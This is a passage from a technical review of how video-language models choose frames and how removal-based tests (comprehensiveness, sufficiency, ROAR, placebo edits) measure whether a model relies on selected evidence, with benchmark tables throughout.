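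eᵢ·r

where eᵢ is the frame's vector and r is at first the question's vector. After each choice, OMP subtracts from the question's vector everything that some combination of the chosen frames' vectors can account for, and r becomes what is left. A near-copy of a chosen frame then scores low. LDDR-select, the first stage of a recent system, also balances relevance against variety. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three benchmarks.

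| Rule | LongVideoBench | Video-MME | LVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 56.54 | 56.37 | 34.54 |
| Top-k | 60.28 | 57.04 | 43.19 |
| Adaptive Keyframe Sampling | 59.16 | 60.59 | 42.87 |
| OMP | 62.23 | 62.22 | 46.35 |
| LDDR-select | 63.20 | 61.93 | 46.93 |

OMP beats uniform sampling by 5.7, 5.9 and 11.8 points. Choosing frames well can help more than adding frames: on hour-long videos from LongVideoBench, eight frames chosen by OMP gave 54.6% accuracy, compared with 47.7% for sixteen uniformly sampled frames. Zhang and colleagues report a larger difference in frame count for ProbFaS, their selector that queries the predictor about a sample of frames. On the LongVideoBench and MLVU benchmarks, 32 frames chosen by ProbFaS matched or beat up to 768 uniformly sampled frames.

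The gain also depends on the predictor, so a caption that calls a set of frames "informative" is incomplete unless it names the model. Khatri gave the same OMP and uniform frames to two sizes of another model, InternVL3. On the long videos of Video-MME, OMP's advantage was 4.2 points with the smaller model and 0.1 with the larger. Frame choice can still affect the larger model's results, since it gained 10.1 points on LVBench.

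Replacing LongCLIP with another image-text model, SigLIP, changed between 67% and 84% of the selected frames on the ten-minute videos. Top-k's accuracy stayed at 60.7%, and OMP's rose from 63.1% to 64.1%. The test was too small to rule out effects of a few percentage points. Still, this is a second case in which very different frames were nearly equally useful, so how useful the frames are doesn't show which ones an answer depends on.

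### When uniform sampling does as well or better

Top-k's tendency to cluster hurts it on questions about a whole video. *Towards Fast and Effective Long Video Understanding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares top-k with uniform sampling on different kinds of question, again using Qwen3-VL-8B. Top-k did better on questions about a single detail but fell 6.2% below uniform sampling on the whole-video questions in LVBench. Those questions are a small part of the benchmark, so the loss isn't visible in the overall average.

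Selection also matters less when the predictor can take more frames. In the same study, top-k's advantage on MLVU shrank from 3.3 points with 32 frames to 2.2 with 64, 0.6 with 128 and 0.3 with 256. With more frames, uniform sampling is less likely to miss the event.

For small models, uniform sampling has sometimes been the best choice. Steunou and colleagues cite a controlled comparison by Brkic and colleagues (2025) in which it was the strongest strategy on Video-MME. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the table above, because top-k gained only 0.67 points on Video-MME in Khatri's study, and a weaker predictor might not answer more accurately when given better frames.

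PEEK, Steunou and colleagues' own selector, quickly lost most of its advantage on short clips as the number of frames increased. It chooses frames for captioning, where there is no question to match. A small network learns from training clips which frames best match the human-written caption, then predicts this for new clips from the images alone. Steunou and colleagues tested four captioning models on two datasets and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. PEEK was significantly better than uniform sampling in all eight combinations of model and dataset with one frame per clip, in five with two frames, in three with four, and in one with eight.

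They also compared two ways of choosing frames from PEEK's scores. One is to take the highest-scoring frames anywhere in the clip, and the other is to take the highest-scoring frame from each of k equal stretches. The table gives CIDEr scores for the captioning model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MSR-VTT, a collection of roughly 15-second clips that PEEK was not trained on.

| Frames | Uniform | Random frame per stretch | Top-k by PEEK score | Best PEEK frame per stretch |
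|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.57 | 35.04 | 32.79 | 34.85 |
| 4 | 40.79 | 39.42 | 36.52 | 40.36 |
| 8 | 42.68 | 43.37 | 39.47 | 42.94 |

Top-k kept the highest-scoring frames but performed worst at every budget. Spreading the frames out recovered the loss but didn't clearly beat picking a random frame from each stretch. Without the random-frame results, readers could credit the learned scores with an improvement that came from coverage. PEEK did better with other captioning models, and with a single frame it beat uniform sampling here too, by 30.64 to 29.18.

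### The most relevant frames against the least relevant

Uniformly sampled frames often contain the evidence, so comparing a selector with uniform sampling can't show whether a question depends on which frames the predictor gets. In *TEMPCORE*, Ok and Lee (2026) instead gave eight models either the 32 most relevant frames or the 32 least relevant ones for video questions from six benchmarks. The models were small by current standards, with between 256 million and 8 billion parameters.

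To rank the frames, Ok and Lee sampled each video at ten frames per second and used SigLIP to score how well each frame matched a text. In their main setting, the text was the question followed by its correct answer. To avoid clusters, they took the best match from each second of video before taking another from any second. They chose the least relevant frames the same way, starting with the worst match from each second, so both sets had similar coverage of the video.

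For each question, they compute a Frame Selection Sensitivity score, or FSS. Let cₘ⁺ be 1 if model m answers correctly from the most relevant frames and 0 if it doesn't, and let cₘ⁻ be the same for the least relevant frames. With M models,

FSS = (1/M) Σ (cₘ⁺ − cₘ⁻)

If six of the eight models answer a question correctly with the most relevant frames and three do with the least relevant, FSS is (6 − 3)/8 = 0.375. Ok and Lee call a question frame-sensitive if its FSS is above 0.15 or below −0.15. Each model contributes 0.125, so a question needs a net change of at least two models to qualify. A negative score means fewer models were right with the most relevant frames than with the least relevant.

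The table gives the average accuracy of the eight models in per cent. The first three benchmarks have clips of up to about three minutes, and the others have mostly longer videos. In the last column, Ok and Lee ranked the frames by the question alone.

| Benchmark | Least relevant | Random | Uniform | Most relevant | Most relevant, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 47.4 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 48.4 |
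| NExTQA | 56.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 59.2 | 58.5 |
| EgoSchema | 32.7 | 37.8 | 38.1 | 39.2 | 34.2 |
| MLVU | 44.1 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 57.3 | 54.9 |
| LongVideoBench | 41.4 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 47.8 | 46.7 |
| Video-MME | 38.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 49.7 | 46.0 |

The gap between the most and least relevant frames averages 3.5 points on the short videos and 10.2 on the long ones. This gap overstates the benefit of selection, because no sensible system would choose the least relevant frames. On the long videos, the most relevant frames beat uniform frames by only about 4 points. The rest of the 10.2 comes from the least relevant frames doing worse than uniform ones.

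Frame choice matters most when the 32 frames are a small share of the candidates. On Video-MME, the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, was 2.1% for videos where the 32 frames made up between a quarter and a half of the candidates, and 18.4% where they made up less than a tenth.

Ok and Lee also estimated the best accuracy that any selector might reach. They moved a window of 32 frames through each video, had the model answer from up to 50 positions, and counted the question as correct if any position gave the right answer. This beat uniform sampling by 25.2 points on long videos and 9.9 on short ones. The estimate is generous because a model that changes its answer from window to window gets many chances to pick the right option. Questions that weren't frame-sensitive also gained 15.3 points on average, compared with 23.7 for those with a positive FSS above the threshold.

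### Answering without any frames

If the models answer a question correctly without any frames, answering it doesn't require particular frames. For their no-frame test, Ok and Lee replaced every frame with a plain grey image and asked the same multiple-choice question. A model can then succeed only through language priors, which are regularities in questions and answers that make some options more likely. If the question is why a man in a kitchen picked up a knife, for example, "to cut the vegetables" is a good guess.

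The scores were often far above chance. On NExTQA, where guessing among the five options would give 20%, Qwen3-VL-8B got 49.8% right from the grey images and 70.5% from uniform frames. Someone who saw only the 70.5% score might greatly overestimate how much of the videos the model had understood.

Ok and Lee summarise the test with a Language Independence Score, or LIS. If cₘ⁰ is 1 when model m answers correctly from the grey images and 0 otherwise,

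LIS = 1 − (1/M) Σ cₘ⁰

A question has a LIS of 1 if no model answers it correctly without frames, and 0 if all eight models do. Ok and Lee treat a question as solvable from text if its LIS is 0.5 or lower, meaning at least four of the eight models got it right. They then divide the remaining questions by FSS. The table shows the percentage of each benchmark's questions in each group.

| Benchmark | Solvable from text | Needs vision, not frame-sensitive | Relevant frames help | Relevant frames hurt |
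|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 33.4 | 61.0 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| NExTQA | 37.0 | 55.7 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| EgoSchema | 20.2 | 60.6 | 16.6 | 2.6 |
| MLVU | 35.6 | 33.4 | 25.2 | 5.8 |
| LongVideoBench | 36.6 | 43.9 | 15.3 | 4.2 |
| Video-MME | 31.3 | 43.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 |

Together, the last two columns show Ok and Lee's main result, that between 5.5% and 31% of questions need both vision and particular frames. They call these questions temporally sensitive and propose them as a separate test set, TempCore. A selector could do badly on them and still score respectably on the full benchmark, since most of the other questions hardly depend on which frames it picks.

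The "solvable from text" column is probably too high. If eight models guessed independently among four options, at least four would be right on about 11% of questions. Models with a shared habit, such as favouring the first option, would be right together more often. On MVBench, which has an average of 3.7 options per question, the eight models scored about 34% on average without frames, and guessing would give roughly 27%. They probably didn't work out all of those correct answers from the text.

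Some models may also have been trained on the benchmark questions. Ok and Lee compared Qwen3-8B, a language model that has never processed video, with Qwen3-VL-8B, which adds training on images and video, without giving either model usable images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.0 to 2.3 points higher on four benchmarks, but 8.7 points higher on Video-MME and 13.3 points higher on LongVideoBench. Ok and Lee could not tell whether these gains came from exposure to the questions or from more practice with multiple choice.

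A correct answer from a grey image shows that the model doesn't need the frames for that answer. It may still use them when they are available, just as the predictor that accepts either the box or the logo uses whichever it finds. Testing this would require frames that contradict the likely answer, such as frames showing a man who picks up the knife and puts it in a drawer.

### Whether the question needs the frames, or the models fail to use them

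In most of these benchmarks, the largest group contains questions that apparently need vision but not particular frames. The evidence might be visible throughout the video, as when a question asks what sport people are playing, or the models might be unable to answer from any frames. A question has an FSS of zero whether all eight models get it right both times or all eight get it wrong both times. On EgoSchema, average accuracy was only 39.2% even with the most relevant frames, so there must be many such failures.

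The choice of models also affects the result. On long videos, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 17.0 points higher with the most relevant frames than with the least relevant, while VideoLLaMA3-2B scored 0.3 points higher. Including a model like VideoLLaMA3-2B moves every FSS towards zero. With eight models like LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Ok and Lee would probably have found more frame-sensitive questions in the same benchmarks.

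Ok and Lee had one person rate 100 questions from 1 to 5 for how much they needed information about time. Questions with a clearly positive FSS averaged 4.66, and those that weren't frame-sensitive averaged 2.98. This supports the measure, but the rater still gave a 4 or 5 to 47.9% of the second group, where frame choice made little difference to the models. One rater and 100 questions are too few to establish that proportion, but the ratings do show that a question may need frames that the models didn't need.

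Questions with a clearly negative FSS had an average rating of 3.55, which was not significantly higher than that of the insensitive questions. Ok and Lee include them among the temporally sensitive questions because the choice of frames changes the answers, but the case for calling them temporal is weaker. Random changes of answer could also put a question in either sensitive group, but they should produce positive and negative scores about equally often. In the six benchmarks, positive scores were 2.9 to 5.9 times as common as negative ones, so most of the positive scores are unlikely to be noise.

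Ok and Lee call frame sensitivity a necessary but not sufficient condition for temporal reasoning, though the limitations they list suggest that it isn't strictly necessary. A question about the order of two events may have a low FSS if both events appear in the most relevant and the least relevant frames, even though a model would have to compare their times to answer it. Testing whether a model does this requires reordering the frames without replacing any. If a model outputs "the person opened the box" for a clip and for the same clip in reverse, its answer doesn't depend on the order.

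These doubts predate current video models. Ok and Lee cite Lei, Berg and Bansal (2023), who found that models could do well on several video benchmarks from a single frame. Cores and colleagues (2025) reported that most tasks in MVBench needed no temporal reasoning, even though its designers chose tasks that should require more than one frame. Qwen3-VL-8B's success on Video-MME with a single well-chosen frame fits this pattern. Ok and Lee also cite tests by Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) in which video models had close to zero accuracy at ordering events. Models with this weakness can still score well on a benchmark that rarely requires them to track the order of events.

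### Ranking frames with the correct answer

Ok and Lee used the correct answer to rank the frames, which a selector would not have in practice. Adding the answer to the question for ranking raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, from 48.1% to 50.4%. The gain was 5.0 points on EgoSchema and 3.7 on Video-MME.

Without the answer, the same method chose frames that beat uniform frames on two long-video benchmarks, MLVU and LongVideoBench, but did slightly or clearly worse on the other four (see the accuracy table). This agrees with Khatri's small gain for top-k on Video-MME. The 10.2-point gap therefore doesn't show what a selector of this kind can achieve.

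Using the answer to rank frames is defensible in a diagnostic meant to find questions for which frame choice could matter. But it also changes what the test measures, because it can favour frames that make that answer look right. Suppose the question is which animal appears after the horse, and the answer is the dog. Ranking by question and answer may fill the "most relevant" set with dogs. A model can then answer "dog" because dogs appear most often in those frames. The least relevant frames contain no dog, so the model fails and the question gets a high FSS. The question would then be included in TempCore as temporally sensitive, even though the model answered it without finding out what came after the horse.

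A better version of the test would also rank the frames using the question paired with each wrong answer. If the models switched to "cat" when their frames contained mostly cats, the high FSS would reflect resemblance between the frames and an option. If they stayed with "dog", the frames would more likely contain evidence about the order.

### What the selector itself responds to

Ok and Lee suggest that a high relevance score may show only that the text resembles a caption, not that the selector understood the question and found the frames that answer it. Image-text models learn from captions, which describe what is in a picture. Words such as "who" and "how many" describe nothing visible, so a question matches any frame poorly, and adding the answer makes the text more like a caption.

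Question length gives this some support. Questions in LongVideoBench average 44 words and describe clothes, furniture and positions in detail, so they already read partly like captions, while an example from MLVU is just "Did I drink water?" Among the long-video benchmarks, adding the answer helped least on LongVideoBench, by 1.1 points.

On the ten-minute videos, Khatri found that adding all the answer options to the question raised OMP's accuracy from 63.1% to 67.0% and changed 53% of its frames. As a control, Khatri replaced the options with ones of similar length from an unrelated video. This changed 54% of the frames and gave an accuracy of 65.3%, so the unrelated options produced more than half of the gain. Accuracy with the unrelated options did not differ statistically significantly from accuracy with the real options or with the question alone. It's therefore unclear why the extra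 text helps, and the results are not firm evidence that the selector used the content of the options.

Ok and Lee had no such control, so some of their 2.3 points might also come from the added text rather than the answer in it. However, they added only the correct answer, while Khatri added every option without marking the right one.

The question has little influence on the choice of some frames. In Khatri's study, the correlation between OMP's remaining question vector and the frame it was choosing fell from 0.233 for the first frame to 0.004 for the eighth. By then, OMP was mostly choosing frames for being unlike those already selected. Khatri also inspected 93 failures on long videos, with a model's help. In 55 of them, several of the eight frames showed distinctive but irrelevant material, such as title cards or unrelated chapters. The failures were not a random sample, so these counts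 don't show how common the problem is. But a person who sees such a set labelled "relevant frames" will naturally look for a connection between each frame and the question, and the later frames may have none.

Matching can also mislead in the opposite way, by following the question's words too closely, as in the earlier television example. Ok and Lee report that for the question "Did the yellow object leave the scene?", SigLIP favours frames that show the object. They suggest this is one reason relevant frames sometimes make answers worse.

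Zhang and colleagues tested whether finding more of the highest-scoring frames would improve accuracy. Scoring every second frame found 51% of the 32 top-scoring frames and a finer search found 86%, but accuracy stayed at about 67%. Selecting more varied frames, using the same scores, raised accuracy from 65.2% to 67.0%. Part of a selector's usefulness can therefore come from how it spreads frames out rather than what it detects in them.

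PEEK has no question to match frames against. Steunou and colleagues checked whether its network had merely learned to prefer good photographs. The network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.01 with sharpness, 0.00 with contrast, and 0.25 with the match between frame and caption that it was trained to predict. These results rule out sharpness and contrast as simple shortcuts, but a correlation of 0.25 leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

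A more direct test of a question-based selector would keep the video but replace the whole question with one about an unrelated video. If most of the selected frames stayed the same, the selection would depend mainly on the video, and the frames could not count as the selector's evidence for that question. If the frames changed, a second test could reword the original question without altering its meaning and check that the selection changed much less.

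## Removing frames and reading the change

A direct way to test whether a model relies on an observation is to remove the observation, run the model again and compare the outputs. The meaning of the result depends on what the tester removes, what they put in its place and whether they retrain the model afterwards.

### Scores for removing and keeping

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models that mark the words behind their answers, gave the two formulas that later work has mostly followed. Let m(x) be the probability of the model's original answer given the whole input x, and let r be the selected observations:

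comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model gives "opens a box" a probability of 0.90 for a ten-frame clip, 0.30 without frames 4 and 5, and 0.85 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the two frames, 0.60, so they are largely necessary. Sufficiency is the drop from keeping only those frames, 0.05, and a low score is good because the model stays almost as confident. Comprehensiveness is negative if removing the selected frames makes the model more confident.

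Both scores depend on how many observations the tester selects, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also computed them for random rankings, since removing almost anything can lower a model's confidence. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.129 for a ranking by attention and 0.058 for a random one. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, attention scored 0.037, barely better than the random ranking's 0.034. LIME did best on both datasets, with 0.187 and 0.212. It alters the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. This gives it an advantage here, because its ranking is based on edits much like the ones in the test.

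For images, *RISE* (2018) introduced deletion and insertion curves. Deletion blanks pixels step by step, starting with those that the explanation ranks highest, and records the probability of the answer after each step. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order. The score is the area under the curve, which is the average probability over the steps:

deletion = average over k of m(x without the top k)

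insertion = average over k of m(the top k alone)

A low deletion score means the top-ranked pixels are necessary, and a high insertion score means they are sufficient. Average comprehensiveness equals m(x) minus the deletion score, and average sufficiency equals m(x) minus the insertion score, provided the fill-in and values of k are the same.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharp maps score higher on the deletion curve and spread-out maps score higher on the insertion curve. It recommends deletion, which starts from the real image, over insertion, which starts from a black one.

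Researchers still use these scores, but in versions that are hard to compare. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which examines how pruning attention layers affects explanations of language models, averages over the top 10% to 50% of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the answer itself changes, so it would not register a fall in the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.55 in a two-way choice.

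### When two frames show the same thing

Suppose frames 4 and 5 each show the open box clearly, and the model answers "yes" if it gets either one. As with the model that accepts either the box or the logo, removing one frame doesn't change the answer, but removing both does.

Shapley values, which average what each frame adds over all possible orders of adding the frames, give both frames some credit:

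φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(frames up to and including i) − v(frames before i)]

Here v is 1 if the model answers "yes" and 0 if it doesn't. Frame 4 adds 1 when it comes before frame 5 and 0 when it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so frames 4 and 5 each get 0.5 and the other eight get 0.

The table compares this model with one that needs both frames.

| Measurement | Either frame is enough | Both frames are needed |
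|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing frame 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after removing frame 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Score with frame 4 alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each frame | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing one frame tests whether the answer needs it when all the others are present, while removing a pair tests whether the answer needs anything in the pair. Shapley values divide the credit among the frames, but they are the same for two models that would react in opposite ways to losing frame 4. They also always add up to the full score, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods built to have this property trivially pass a test for it.

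This kind of redundancy is normal in video. If the box stays open for 20 frames and any one of them is enough, removing a single frame gives a drop of 0, and each of the 20 has a Shapley value of 0.05. Removing the whole event makes more sense. If its location is unknown, trying every group of frames is rarely possible, because 128 frames already form 8,128 pairs. Removing whole shots or stretches of time is a workable compromise.

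Redundancy also helps explain why different measures of faithfulness conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares comprehensiveness and sufficiency with infidelity, which measures how well an explanation's scores predict the effects of many edits:

infidelity = average over edits of (sum of the removed frames' scores − observed drop)²

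When either frame is enough, a perfect explanation would have to score frames 4 and 5 at 0 each, yet have the scores add up to 1, which is impossible. If the tester makes the three removals equally often, infidelity is lowest when each frame scores one third, so even the Shapley values are not the best choice by this measure.

A selector that keeps only frame 4 gets a perfect sufficiency score and a comprehensiveness of zero. The zero shows that the selection left out evidence that could support the answer, but the model may still have relied on frame 4.

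With hard selection, the tester must also decide whether to run the selector again. If we delete frame 4 from the video and rerun the whole system, the selector may pick frame 5 instead, leaving the answer unchanged. To learn what the predictor does without frame 4, we can delete it from the frames already selected. DeYoung and colleagues applied neither test to models with hard selection, which they considered faithful by construction. The digit classifier that worked from a single pixel shows why such models need testing too.

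### Missing evidence or a strange input

Removing a frame usually means replacing it with something else, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. If no training clip contained a sudden black frame, the model never learned how to respond to one. A model that detects movement might treat the black frame as a large, sudden change and become less confident, whatever the original frame showed. The drop in confidence may then be caused by the unfamiliar replacement rather than by the loss of evidence.

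Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the usual form of this objection too weak. For a single trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the features caused the drop. Training on such inputs might have changed how the model reacted, but it would also have produced a different model.

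Their own objection is that the score may not reflect what the model learned from the data, as people expect it to. On inputs unlike anything in training, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting values of the parameters. In their example, BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester replaces each word with the mask token, BERT's marker for a missing word. Every drop is then the difference between the model's output for the word and its output for the mask token alone, which the training data did not determine.

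*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that the scores may have little to do with a model's ordinary behaviour. It adds a component that detects missing input words and adjusts the output accordingly. On a dataset of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65, while the F1 score on complete inputs stayed at 58.2 out of 100. Removal tests measure only the difference between a model's outputs on complete and incomplete inputs, and its outputs on incomplete inputs can change without affecting those on complete ones.

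### Other ways to fill the gap

One response is to look for a less disruptive way to replace the removed input. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models and ten models of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on each of two datasets. They then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five ways and compared the drops in accuracy. Since the same tokens were missing each time, they took a larger drop as a sign that the input was less like the model's training data.

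Using the mask token or blocking attention to the removed words worked best. Replacing words with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token, and cutting them out and closing the gap was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model produced the most natural text but was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Perhaps the invented words sometimes supported the wrong label. If so, accuracy depends on more than how strange the edited text is.

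Video has a similar problem. Copying frame 5 over frame 4 avoids a black flash, but it puts the open box back in the clip.

### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a more thorough remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every image with the explanation method under test.
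2. Replace the top-ranked share, say 30%, with a constant value in all training and test images.
3. Train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy.

The retrained model has learned from images with such gaps, so the gaps being unfamiliar no longer explains a loss of accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they knew which features were informative, and the retrained models lost no accuracy until those features were removed.

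The method takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used 120 training runs to compare eight explanation methods at five levels of removal, with three runs for each combination. It used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, because the larger ImageNet would have taken too long.

Accuracy can also hold steady until most of the input has been removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that for three well-known explanation methods, accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Those methods may have ranked useless pixels first, or the remaining pixels may have contained the same information as the removed ones. Hooker and colleagues note that if features are fully redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

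The new model may also learn from the gaps themselves. If an explanation method marks exactly the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. Jethani and colleagues raised this problem, and their evaluator EVAL-X trains on random gaps to avoid it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found another distortion, a persistent bias towards blurry maps. This fits an observation in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*. Smoothing one method's maps, which adds no information about the model, brought its ROAR result level with those of two methods whose maps were already smooth.

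A more basic limitation is that ROAR doesn't test the original model. In the example of the clips with a box and a logo, the original model answers "yes" only if it finds the logo. If we blank frame 1 in every clip and train a new model, the new model learns to detect the box and gets every clip right, so ROAR shows no loss. But the original model would answer "no" to every altered clip.

The original model affects ROAR only through the ranking. Once we choose to blank frame 1, the retrained model comes out the same whether the original used the box, the logo, both or either. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same distinction, noting that a removal curve without retraining measures a particular model, while ROAR is more informative about which features matter in the dataset. Here ROAR shows that the labels remain predictable without the logo, which is useful for cleaning up the data but doesn't help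 us decide whether to trust the model already in use.

### Training with gaps from the start

Hase and colleagues prefer to get the model used to missing tokens before testing it. During training, they give it each input twice with the same label, once complete and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They can then test the same model that does the task, which neither ROAR nor a separate evaluator like EVAL-X allows.

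Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. When tokens were missing, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than for ordinary models, and the choice of replacement for those tokens hardly mattered any more. This training also meets the condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that training must prepare a model for the altered inputs.

Training models with gaps changed the scores a great deal. Hase and colleagues tried many random selections for each input and kept the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best comprehensiveness was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained with gaps. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the best sufficiency rose from −1.5 to 15.4 (lower is better). They explain that selections that push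 a model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

The 24-point difference in BoolQ scores can't be attributed entirely to gaps being unfamiliar to the model, because training with gaps also teaches a model to answer from whatever evidence remains, so it may depend less on any one passage. The two scores come from different models. That is acceptable for a developer who intends to deploy the model trained with gaps, but the method doesn't help an outsider who has to test a finished model. Hase and colleagues also don't claim to have completely removed the influence of random starting values.

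### Blank frames or a shorter clip

For video, the form of removal matters even before anyone tests a model, because it affects what a selector learns. Masking blanks a frame but keeps its place, while compaction removes it and closes the gap. Many video networks use temporal convolutions, which combine each frame with its neighbours inside a small window. With a window of three frames, the output at frame t is

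yₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ + c·xₜ₊₁

where the network learns a, b and c. Suppose the selector keeps frames 2 and 7 out of ten. With masking, the window around frame 7 contains a blank, frame 7 and another blank. With compaction, frame 2 moves in next to frame 7.

Let a = −1, b = 1 and c = 0, so that the network detects change by subtracting the previous frame from the current one. If an open box has the value 1 and the box is open in both frames, compaction gives 1 − 1 = 0 at frame 7, correctly showing no change. Masking gives 1 − 0 = 1, as if the box had just appeared.

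In *Train What You Run*, Kubaty, Saladkou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a selector is trained with one form of removal and then used with the other. They used ActivityNet, a collection of videos labelled by activity. A selector keeps two, four or six of ten candidate frames, and a classifier called X3D-S recognises the activity. The classifier was trained first, on short clips of randomly chosen frames, and then kept fixed. The selectors differed only in how they were trained. They had the same architecture, and in use they all passed on a shortened clip.

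One selector trained on clips in which zeros replaced the dropped frames. Another followed the method in *OCSampler* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2022), which draws a set of frames, runs the classifier on them as one short clip and trains the selector by reinforcement learning. The reward increases with how much more probable the correct label is with those frames than with uniformly sampled ones.

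Kubaty and colleagues' own method, ProbConv, computes what a convolution window would contain on average after compaction. If the selector keeps frame t with probability pₜ, the expected most recent kept frame is

aₜ = pₜxₜ + (1 − pₜ)aₜ₋₁

When every pₜ is 0 or 1, this is exactly the neighbour that compaction would produce. The selector can therefore learn how keeping or dropping a frame changes the windows of the surrounding frames.

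The table gives mean average precision (mAP) in per cent, which measures how well the classifier ranks videos of each activity above the others. The results for trained selectors are averages of three runs.

| Selection | 2 of 10 frames | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 61.78 | 72.22 | 75.59 |
| Trained on zero-filled clips | 60.53 | 71.87 | 77.07 |
| ProbConv, trained on its top-scoring frames | 67.38 | 74.60 | 77.57 |
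| OCSampler method, retrained | 69.45 | 75.59 | 78.74 |
| ProbConv, trained on randomly drawn sets | 69.89 | 76.06 | 78.79 |
| All ten frames | 73.69 | 79.36 | 80.20 |

With two frames, the selector trained on zero-filled clips did slightly worse than uniform sampling, which involves no learning. That difference is not much larger than the variation between runs, but the selector also scored about 9 points below the best two methods, which is far too large a gap to be chance. The fairest comparison is with the version of ProbConv that also trained on its top-scoring frames, which did almost 7 points better. The two versions of ProbConv differ by 2.5 points, so how a method selects frames during training also matters. With six frames, the clips have fewer gaps, and the selector trained on zero-filled clips beats uniform sampling.

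Looking at the frames would not have revealed the problem. When the selector trained on zeros kept four frames, 73.6% of them fell within the stretches annotators had marked as the action, compared with 73.4% for the OCSampler method and the better version of ProbConv. But on average it shared only 1.8 of its four frames with the OCSampler selector, hardly more than the 1.6 expected by chance, while selectors from two training runs of the OCSampler method shared 3.4.

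Another experiment by Kubaty and colleagues suggests that a selector trained with zeros learns to keep neighbouring patches together. In VideoMamba, a network that processes a video as one long series of patches, 57% of the patches that survived selection still had their preceding neighbour after training with zeros, compared with 37% after training with ProbConv. In a zero-filled sequence, a window holds useful context only if the neighbours survive too, so keeping runs of adjacent patches helps. Compaction gives every patch neighbours anyway, so keeping runs wastes part of the budget. The tendency was weaker in the ActivityNet experiment, where the selector trained on zeros kept three frames in a row in 38% of videos, compared with 33% to 34% for the others.

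Someone who removes frames to test a finished model must also choose between closing the gap and leaving blank frames in it. X3D-S learned from short clips, so closing the gap keeps the input closer to its training data than blank frames would. For a model that learned from frames at regular intervals, closing the gap may be the larger departure from training, because cutting frames 4 and 5 makes a hand jump between frames 3 and 6. If the answer changes under one form of removal but not the other, the lost evidence alone can't explain the change. It also helps to compare the effect with that of removing the same number of frames elsewhere in the clip.

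## Comparing the loss of evidence with a placebo edit

Some models get worse after any edit. If a tester blacks out frames 4 and 5 of the ten-frame clip and such a model becomes less confident, it will look as if the model relied on the box, even though blacking out frames 7 and 8 would have lowered its confidence just as much. To check for this, the tester can add a placebo edit, which is the same edit applied to the same number of frames without the evidence, and compare the two drops in confidence.

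Suppose a model's confidence falls by 2 units when an edit removes whatever the model relies on. The placebo blacks out two of the other eight frames at random, so it removes the logo in frame 1 a quarter of the time.

| What lowers the model's confidence | Drop with frames 4 and 5 black | Average drop with two other frames black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the box | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Losing the logo | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
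| Any two black frames | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only losing both the box and the logo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blacking out frames 4 and 5 causes the same drop in the model that reads the box and the model that reacts to any black frames, so only the placebo edit can distinguish them. The difference between the evidence drop and the placebo drop is zero both for the model that reacts to any black frames and for the model that accepts either cue, so a tester should report the two drops as well as the difference.

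### One answer and three versions of the video

*Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to audit video models on temporal grounding, in which a model predicts when a described event happens. For example, the annotated answer for "another person is fixing a doorknob" is 13.2 to 23.7 seconds.

Benchmarks score such answers by intersection over union (IoU), the time the predicted and annotated intervals share divided by the total time they cover. A prediction of 15 to 25 seconds shares 8.7 seconds with the doorknob annotation, and the two together cover 11.8 seconds, so the IoU is 0.74. A prediction counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

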